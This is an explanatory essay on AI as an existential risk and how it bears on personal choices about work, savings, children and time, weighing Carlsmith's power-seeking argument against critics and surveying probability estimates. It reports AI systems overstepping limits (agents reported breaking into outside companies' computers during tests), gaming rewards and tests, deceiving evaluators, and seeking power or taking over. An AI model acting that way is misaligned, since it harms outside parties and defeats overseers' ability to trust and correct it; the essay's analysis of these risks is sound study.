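# AI as an existential risk, and what it means for how to spend one's time

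## What an existential risk is and which decisions it touches

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. AI is on the list because some researchers expect developers to build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They think humans might not survive it or might permanently lose control.

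Much of the writing on existential risk from AI concerns what governments, companies and donors should do. But someone who takes the risk seriously also has to decide which job to do, whether to save for an old age they may not reach, whether to have a child, and how to spend a free evening. These decisions depend partly on which outcome the risk refers to.

### Which disasters count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover. He called a risk endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. His examples fill a small grid:

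| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| One country or people | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom put in the last cell any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he changed this definition so that extinction had to be "premature" and the lost potential had to be for "desirable" development. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the first change in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. The second change matters because a civilisation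 could survive, grow enormously rich and still be worth very little. In one of Bostrom's cases, machines replace people but turn out to have no conscious experience, so nobody is left to enjoy the great wealth that remains.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in the United Nations' Human Development Report (2020). He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord deliberately left vague how much of the potential must be lost. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the research group Convergence Analysis suggested adding "the vast majority" to the definition, since "destruction" on its own could mean total destruction. A workable definition close to all of these is that an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another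 event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

Extinction is the easiest kind of existential catastrophe to picture. About 65 million years ago, an asteroid ten kilometres across threw dust and ash so high that rain could not wash it out. The planet cooled for years, and every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms died. A similar strike would be a clear example, but Ord puts the chance at 1 in 1.5 million in a typical century, which is too low to worry about much.

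Humanity can permanently lose its potential even if billions of people survive. Greaves describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls this an unrecoverable dystopia, and lists it beside unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never recovers. Such a loss may not look like a disaster when it happens. Ord compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child (quoted by Convergence Analysis). Nobody suffers immediately, but the choice may have prevented most of what the child could have done.

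Some disasters are terrible and worldwide but recoverable. The 1918 influenza killed 3 to 6% of the world's population, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). It was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors carried on and humanity's prospects remained more or less intact. Bostrom counts even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity as a whole, though terminal for the people it persecuted. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

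Whether an event belongs in the last cell depends on what happens for centuries afterwards, so the label is partly a forecast. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. The same would be true of people who had just lost control of an AI system.

An existential risk is different from an existential catastrophe, though writers often use the first term for both. A risk can be real for the people facing it even if the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who ran it did not know this and could only act on what they knew.

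### Why the last one percent might matter most

Much of the concern with existential risk, as against large disasters in general, goes back to a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit imagined three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought each was worse than the one before, and asked which of the two steps was bigger. He expected most people to pick the step from peace to the war that kills 99%, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger.

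Counting deaths leads to the opposite answer. In a world of about eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million, or about 1% of the total.

Eighty million survivors, more people than live in France, could start again. David Thorstad, who criticises some of the larger claims about existential risk, grants in *High Risk, Low Reward* that they would probably rebuild. If nobody survives, human civilisation ends after a few thousand years, on a planet that Parfit expected to stay habitable for at least another billion. On Parfit's view, going from 80 million survivors to none therefore means losing those 80 million lives and everything that later generations would have done and enjoyed.

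This depends on two nontrivial assumptions. One is that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they instead stayed at subsistence level forever, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the loss would already have happened at the first step.

The other assumption is that it is bad if future people never come to exist. Someone who accepts total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the larger its sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives, will naturally agree. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear, because on that view an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Greaves notes that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be enormously bad, and a few think it would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.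 A reader who rejects Parfit's conclusion must still consider the deaths of eight billion living people, but loses the reason for thinking extinction so much worse than a war that kills almost everyone.

### Expected value

Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will happen, so any decision about it has to take into account both how bad it would be and how likely it is. The standard way to do this is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

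Suppose a cyclist has a bicycle worth 600 dollars and a 5% chance that someone steals it this year. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 600, or 30 dollars. A better lock costs 20 dollars and would cut the chance of theft to 1% and her expected loss to 6 dollars. That is a reduction of 24 dollars, more than the price of the lock, so on these numbers she should buy it. The expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes, and by the end of the year she will have lost either the whole bicycle or nothing.

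Suppose the same cyclist owns a house worth 300,000 dollars that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The fire is fifty times less likely than the theft, but its expected cost is 300 dollars, ten times that of the theft. Some people think that even a small probability of an existential catastrophe deserves serious attention because, as with the fire, a large enough loss can outweigh a low probability.

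A precaution can be justified without showing that the danger is real, as long as the danger can't be ruled out and the stakes are high enough. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not be home to a hungry lion. Staying out is sensible if the expected harm of going in is greater than the expected benefit.

The bicycle calculation is easy because the cyclist can look up theft rates and knows what she paid. With AI, informed people's estimates of the probability differ by large factors. They also disagree about the size of the loss, partly because they disagree about whose loss to count.

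### Prudence and morality

Bostrom observes that judging how serious a risk is requires a standard of evaluation, such as what a particular person wants or what is ethically valuable. He sets the first aside because he is asking what society's and individuals' priorities ought to be, but someone planning her own life needs both standards.

Prudential reasons come from how one's own life will go, and moral reasons, in the sense used here, come from what one owes to other people. The possibility of an existential catastrophe raises the prudential question of what it is sensible to do if one's life may be cut short, and the moral question of what one owes to others if someone might prevent the catastrophe.

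People often confuse moral reasons for changing their lives in response to AI risk with self-interested ones. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone is likely to hear both "then why haven't you quit your job to stop it?" and "then why are you still paying into a pension?" The first question assumes a moral duty and the second assumes self-interest, and acting on one would lead to a quite different life from acting on the other.

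Parfit's three outcomes show how far apart the two standards can be. For someone who cares only about her own survival, a war that kills 99% of people means a 99% chance of dying, and a war that kills everyone raises that to 100%. Nearly all the harm to her comes from the step between peace and the 99% war, and extinction is not much worse for her than dying in a car crash.

The two questions also depend on different facts. Prudence depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is and when it might come, while the moral case for working on the problem depends on how much the work would change. Work that barely benefits the person doing it can still do a lot of good. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a year of someone's work would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Her own chance of survival would rise by one in a billion, and it would be odd to give up a weekend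 for that. But eight billion people would get the same improvement, so in expectation she would save eight lives, not counting future generations.

A person can therefore have one of these reasons without the other. If the danger were high and nobody could do anything about it, she would have good reason to travel now and see her friends more, but no reason to retrain as a safety researcher. If the danger were low but easy to reduce, she could plan for a normal lifespan and might still have a strong moral reason to help. The choice is hard when the danger is both substantial and reducible, because she then has reason both to enjoy the next ten years while she has them and to spend them working harder.

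Neither reason settles the matter by itself. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. But he offers it only for action out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he says there are other moral ends. He also rejects the rule of always choosing the action with the best worst case. Since no one can ever exclude imminent extinction, anyone following that rule would have to plan for it and start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he finds implausible. The probability matters too, because a 1% chance of dying early calls for different plans than a 50% chance.

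The two don't always conflict. Some people enjoy working on hard problems with colleagues they like. And most parents' lives go better if their children's lives go well, so their self-interest extends somewhat beyond their own deaths.

### Ana's decisions

Ana is an invented person, and every figure about her is an assumption. She is 30 and works as a statistician at an insurance company for 60,000 dollars a year. Her week has 40 paid hours and 30 free ones. She may want a child. She has read that some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, and she can neither accept this nor quite dismiss it. Four decisions are open:

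- Her work. She could stay at the insurer, or look for a job that helps to reduce the risk. The reasons for moving are mostly moral, while a pay cut would be a prudential reason against it.
- Her savings. Money she puts into a pension at 30 is of little use to her if she dies at 45. This is mainly a prudential matter, although she could also give some of the money away.
- A child. Here she has to think about her own happiness and about the child, who would live under the same risk. A child would also take up many of the hours she might otherwise spend on something else.
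- Her free hours. Thirty hours a week is room for friends, exercise and a holiday now and then, or for a good deal of study and volunteering. It is not room for all of it.

To decide well she needs answers to a series of questions, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Could advanced AI really cause an existential catastrophe?
2. If so, what probability should she plan with, and over how many years?
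3. How much would be lost?
4. How much difference could her own effort make, given what others already do?
5. How much of her life does morality require her to give to the problem?
6. Should the risk change what she does about saving, studying and having a child?
7. How should she divide her time between reducing the risk and enjoying what she has?
8. How would she notice that worrying about it had begun to harm her?

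She may not need all eight. If she concludes that AI could not cause such a catastrophe, she can go back to her ordinary plans. If she concludes that it could but that nothing she does would matter, the moral case for changing jobs mostly disappears. She would still have to decide about her pension, because what her savings are worth to her depends on whether she lives to spend them.

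## Deciding whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Ana's first question is whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe at all. Nobody can run the experiment, so she has to judge an argument and the evidence for its parts. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote one of the most detailed versions for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. Later writers have often worked from it, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to his. Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

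1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power against their designers' intentions than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, which he puts at more than a trillion dollars in total.
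5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the argument fails if any one of them does.

### What the premises mean

The systems in premise 1 have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, meaning they use a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. Their model is good enough for them to predict what would happen if they had more computing power, or if someone tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no model of anything outside the board. A system could have all three properties and still fall well short of superintelligence.

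Carlsmith sees no reason to think human ability is the upper limit. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs about two billion cycles a second, and a computer can be as big as a warehouse.

The argument for Premise 2 is mainly that AI systems that can plan are more useful. Running a company or a laboratory means choosing actions by their likely results, and a machine that couldn't do this would be of limited help. Carlsmith admits that many tasks, such as translation, may not require planning, and that people are bad at predicting which abilities a task requires. He would be reassured if planning turned out to be unnecessary. But developers now compete to build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, so the premise looks stronger than it did in 2021.

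Premise 3 is about misaligned AI, but Carlsmith is concerned with only some kinds of misalignment. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objective, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but engineers could notice the problem and turn the system off. The danger would be much greater if the system hid what it was doing or stopped the engineers from correcting it.

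In premise 4, Carlsmith expects such behaviour because power helps with almost any objective. Money, computers and not being switched off are useful both for supplying electricity and for winning elections. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. In one OpenAI experiment, two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, yet both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the game. The game was simple, and Carlsmith suspects the researchers designed it to see whether the agents would learn to use tools.

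People don't seem to seek power all the time, which might count against the idea that AI systems would. Carlsmith replies that it depends on how easy the power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable AI system might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

Premise 5 could come true if many AI systems left humans with no say in what happens to the planet, even if those systems competed with each other and no single machine took over the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say now, although no one human rules the planet. The AI systems would face obstacles, because chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and frightened governments might ban whole classes of systems. Carlsmith thinks corrections such as bans could well be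 enough to prevent this outcome. But they could fail if AI abilities grew too fast for people to react, if safe systems remained more expensive or less capable than risky ones, or if nobody noticed the misbehaviour. He offers a partial comparison to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

Someone who expects AI systems to build a good future without us could reject the last premise, though it may look obvious. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence brings better goals. For example, making a program smarter won't change its objective from losing at chess to winning. He also allows that sharing power with AI might one day be right, provided that humans choose to.

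Most of the dispute is about premises 3, 4 and 5.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers mostly train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour, rather than by writing down its objectives. The result can differ from what they wanted in two well-documented ways.

Reward mis-specification means developers reward the wrong thing. For example, researchers who wanted an AI system to finish a boat race rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, as a stand-in for racing well. The system learned to score without racing by driving in circles and hitting the same blocks again and again.

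Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Collecting keys helped it open more chests during training, so nothing in the training separated the two goals, and the agent learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests.

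Both mistakes were easy to see, and developers can usually fix mistakes they can see. Carlsmith is concerned about systems whose work people can't check. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it not to lie, or only not to tell lies they would catch. The system would behave the same way in either case as long as the developers were good at catching lies. A system that has the wrong objective and understands its situation well might also behave well during tests in order to be deployed.

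Carlsmith uses an analogy that partly explains why anyone would release a dangerous AI system. He asks the reader to imagine genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, that will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about people and would take over if that got them more food. Even so, the pressure to use them in a pandemic would be enormous, and a company that refused would lose ground to one that used them.

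### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

Their first premise in arguing that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and not only that it could, is that training normally produces misaligned systems. They think developers grow AI systems without understanding what is inside them, and that the systems' goals will be only loosely connected to what the developers rewarded. The usual comparison is to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans who understand this still use birth control.

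They then argue that humans would not survive if a superintelligence pursued almost any such goal. Even without hating anyone, it would have other uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. They don't think humans could win the conflict.

Finally, they argue that humanity gets only one try. Developers can test their safety methods on weaker systems, but the methods have to work on the first system able to kill everyone, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

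Each of these additions is open to dispute. Carlsmith points out that developers control training far more closely than any species controlled human evolution, though he isn't sure that the control will be good enough. He also warns against assuming that a system better than humans could do anything. The claim about a single try is weaker if abilities grow slowly, because developers would then see many smaller failures in systems only slightly less capable than the dangerous one. Carlsmith's argument could hold even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about all of this, since it requires only that some systems go badly astray and doesn't rely on superintelligence.

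### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but denies that this tells us what AI systems will do. He thinks writers on the subject run together three claims:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

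Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few people rob banks. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most people find the idea unattractive.

An AI system would therefore need to be extremely misaligned. One that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. A system might place little value on humans keeping power, or it might value something else so highly that it would accept their losing it. The examples of boats going in circles and agents hoarding keys don't show that training will produce misalignment this extreme.

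Thorstad also thinks language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the old stories less plausible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that people ask to cure cancer as fast as possible, and that gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. This could happen if designers had to write the goal as a simple formula and the machine knew nothing else about human wishes. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was a quick cure. When he asked whether it would give everyone cancer, the model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. It also rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests shut.

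Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on a counting argument. In a simplified version, an agent chooses between two doors. One door leads only to permanent shutdown. The other leads to three outcomes, and the agent can pick whichever it likes best. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and in three quarters of them the best outcome is behind the second door. So for most possible sets of values, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

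Thorstad makes three criticisms of using this theorem to predict catastrophe. The simplest is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent can keep its options open in order to save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

Thorstad's next criticism uses an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown outcome with many harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep forever. With ten of these behind the first door and three outcomes behind the second, the same method puts the best outcome behind the first door in ten of every thirteen orderings. By this reasoning, developers could make AI safe by offering it many harmless outcomes. If this seems absurd, because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting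 outcomes as much the same, then counting outcomes is a bad way to predict behaviour.

His last criticism is that a set of values can be possible without being likely. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Reversing that preference would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways for him to be a criminal. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because the values he got from his upbringing weren't random, and developers don't pick an AI system's values at random either.

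This last criticism seems right, so the theorem can't replace evidence about which goals real training methods produce. We need that evidence to know whether dangerous goals are likely.

### Understanding right and wrong is not enough

Carlsmith anticipated the point about moral understanding. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, since they must do so to be useful. The hard part is getting them to pursue it. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well and still act against them.

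GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence that it cares about human welfare, because a system that had only learned what people like to hear would also have refused. Thorstad's test was also a conversation, in which the model had nothing to gain from the harmful plan and no means of carrying it out. But he does establish that an AI system is unlikely to give everyone tumours through a simple misunderstanding if it can explain why doing so is wrong. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain why a system would cause one despite knowing that it was wrong.

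The other reply is that Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, while Carlsmith claims only, in premise 4, that some deployed systems will seek power harmfully. If companies around the world release thousands of different systems, nearly all of them could be as unwilling as Thorstad to seek catastrophic power, and one might still be willing. Carlsmith compares such a system to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. Unlike a plane crash, a virus keeps spreading, and a capable AI system could likewise copy itself and become harder to stop as it gained resources.

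However, one failure would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe only if nobody could contain it. People could use the well-behaved systems to find the bad one and defend against it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. One guest, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, relied on a similar idea. He argued that a personal AI assistant would block an AI persuasion attack as a filter blocks spam, and that discoveries would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replied in effect that permanent safety would require hugely complex software to run for a century or more without a single error, and that an existential risk allows no second chance.

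LeCun's defences would help much less if all the systems failed together. Companies train their models in similar ways, so most of them could share the same flaw. Thorstad's "wide range" then matters again, because a flaw in nearly every system would be far harder to contain than a flaw in one. So premise 4 is easier to defend with the "single failure" reply than premise 5 is.

### Losing control gradually

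Humanity could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them faster or better, until humans no longer had any real influence. Writers call this gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe it as a transfer of authority that gradually reduces human agency and eventually removes any realistic means of restoring it. It need not begin with a disaster, and people might stay alive and even prosperous throughout.

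Suppose the insurance company where Ana works lets an AI system settle its claims. At first she and her colleagues review the decisions, and they can go back to settling claims themselves if they dislike the results. Ten years later, the people who knew how to do that have retired, rival firms have cut their prices by using similar systems, and going back would bankrupt the company. Nobody has seized control, and the system may be doing exactly what its makers intended. If the same thing happened in banks, armies, courts and ministries, voters might no longer be able to change much.

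This route can lead to catastrophe even if no AI system has any interest in power, so Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to it. The cause would be competition, as in Carlsmith's chimpanzee example.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the loss of control would be permanent. People often delegate without losing control for good, as when shareholders dismiss managers or voters replace governments. Sienicki and Sienicki state that delegation alone proves nothing, since humans may keep the right to decide, other suppliers to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An insurer that finds it expensive to stop relying on AI could still do so if a law required all its rivals to stop too. The loss would be an existential catastrophe only if that sort of correction became impossible everywhere, and nobody has shown that it would.

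The distinction between extinction and loss of control matters to Ana's plans, because she might well live to collect her pension if humanity lost control slowly and in comfort. Extinction is harder to bring about than a takeover or a slow loss of influence, because people live in many places under different conditions and some might adapt even to a very severe disaster. An argument that AI could take power from humanity therefore needs a further step to show that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares try to provide that step, but Carlsmith doesn't need it because he counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

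### Whether anyone could test the claim

A sceptic may say that no evidence could count against the case for existential risk from AI, because worried people treat misbehaviour by AI systems as a warning and good behaviour as a sign that the systems are hiding their true goals. Carlsmith's view is open to this objection. He says that signs of power-seeking in early systems should alarm us, but also that such signs may become rarer as systems get better at predicting which behaviour people will catch, whether or not the systems have become any safer.

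The complaint is fair against anyone who treats good behaviour as evidence of danger. Good behaviour should make misalignment at least somewhat less likely, because aligned systems always behave well and misaligned ones only sometimes do. How much less likely depends on how well a misaligned system could fake good behaviour. Good behaviour is considerable evidence of alignment in a system too simple to recognise a test, and weaker evidence in a very sophisticated one.

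Some parts of the claim can be tested. Researchers can check whether training against one kind of lie reduces other kinds, and whether agents from different companies fail in the same ways. They can also look for ways to read a system's objectives from its internal workings, which would mean they no longer had to rely on behaviour alone. But no test short of the catastrophe itself could confirm the whole chain of steps. A known fault in training doesn't establish a probability of extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step isn't automatically evidence for the rest.

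Koçak and colleagues collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from the podcast, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the study relied on language models for the sorting. If the finding holds more widely, new evidence could in principle change minds on both sides, although the most useful evidence may come late.

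### What happened in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, described systems that excelled at some hard problems but failed at simple ones. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. But leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. A system with those weaknesses could hardly plan and carry out a takeover, so on this evidence AI systems did not yet fully have the abilities in Carlsmith's premise 1.

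They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A company might therefore release a model without noticing its dangerous abilities. This fits Carlsmith's worry about good behaviour in testing, although a model can recognise a test without having a hidden goal.

More direct evidence came in the summer. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised them to attack an outside company. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, also during tests.

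These incidents count against the most reassuring reading of Thorstad. During a test, the agents pursued a goal outside a simulated game by gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations' computers. The incidents also show that moral understanding may do little to prevent such behaviour, because models of this generation can presumably explain why breaking into a company's computers is wrong.

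These incidents fall far short of an AI causing a catastrophe in pursuit of its goals. The developers had set these agents hacking tasks, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from an agent asked to book a holiday. Breaking into an organisation's computers is also far less serious than gaining lasting control over humanity. And people discovered what had happened and responded, with OpenAI pausing part of its training for a time.

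Carlsmith warns, though, that noticing a problem is different from solving it, and pausing training doesn't by itself change what training produces. The year's events strengthen premise 4 and give some support to premise 3. They provide much less evidence about premise 5, since none of these agents held on to power once people intervened, and nobody has yet had to contain a much more capable system.

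### Possible enough to plan for

Ana can accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without thinking that it probably will. A catastrophe is probable only if it is likely that either all six of Carlsmith's premises are true or AI causes one some other way. For example, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Carlsmith put the overall chance well below a half.

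It would also be a mistake to dismiss the danger because one version of the argument is weak. Thorstad shows that the usefulness of power doesn't prove that AI systems will disempower humanity, but he doesn't show, or claim to show, that they won't. To rule the danger out, Ana would need a good reason to think both that one of the premises is false and that gradual disempowerment can't happen, and she doesn't have one. Systems that outperform people at hacking or scientific research look closer than they did in 2021, companies plainly want to build them, training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended, and agents have already taken access that nobody gave them.

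The mere possibility of an AI catastrophe isn't enough to justify planning for it, for the reason Bostrom gave against always planning for the worst case. But unlike other catastrophes that are merely impossible to rule out, researchers can describe how this one might happen and have observed some of the early steps. The later steps, from a break-in to the permanent loss of human power, are still mostly conjecture. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

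Ana can therefore consider an AI catastrophe possible enough to plan for even though she expects it won't happen, much as her employer does with a fire in any one house.

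## Choosing a probability and a time span to plan with

Ana's employer prices fire insurance using records of thousands of past fires. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so people estimate the probability of one either by combining probabilities for each step of an argument or by judging it directly. Researchers call the result p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and their estimates range from almost 0% to more than 99%.

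### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability and multiplied them together.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive | 40% | 21% |
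| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5% in April 2021 and called it subjective and highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

He called the estimate unstable, and small changes to the probabilities in the table do change it a lot. Raising every probability by ten points (stopping at 100%) would make the product about 13%, and lowering them all by ten points would make it 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 deserves 40% or 50%. A reader who now takes the first two premises for granted gets about 10% without changing the other four.

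Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the probability of each premise before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3% overall, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. In his Alignment Newsletter summary, he treats the product of Carlsmith's probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that make one of the premises false. Gradual disempowerment is one example.

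Some critics think the method itself pushes the answer down. Carlsmith's list makes it look as if six things must go wrong before humanity loses control. One reviewer, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose this takes four successes, each with an invented 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of never reaching that state. Carlsmith, replying to comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, accepted that splitting a claim into stages can mislead, but added that leaving it whole can hide how many separate things have to be true. Both points are fair, and Ana could reasonably try the calculation each way.

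### Surveys of experts

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and about 10% replied. In its main question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%.

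The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures. The commentator Richard Hanania quotes the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* So a quarter of these researchers thought the chance was 1% or less, and another quarter 25% or more.

A year earlier, the median answer to the same question was 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in that survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts published the newer results in September 2026, but respondents answered before that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

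For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 answered. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

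Field suggests that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. He may be right, but people who are already worried are more likely to study the arguments, just as people who believe in astrology are more likely to study it. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make researchers good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters had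 earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which may not help much with a question about 2100.

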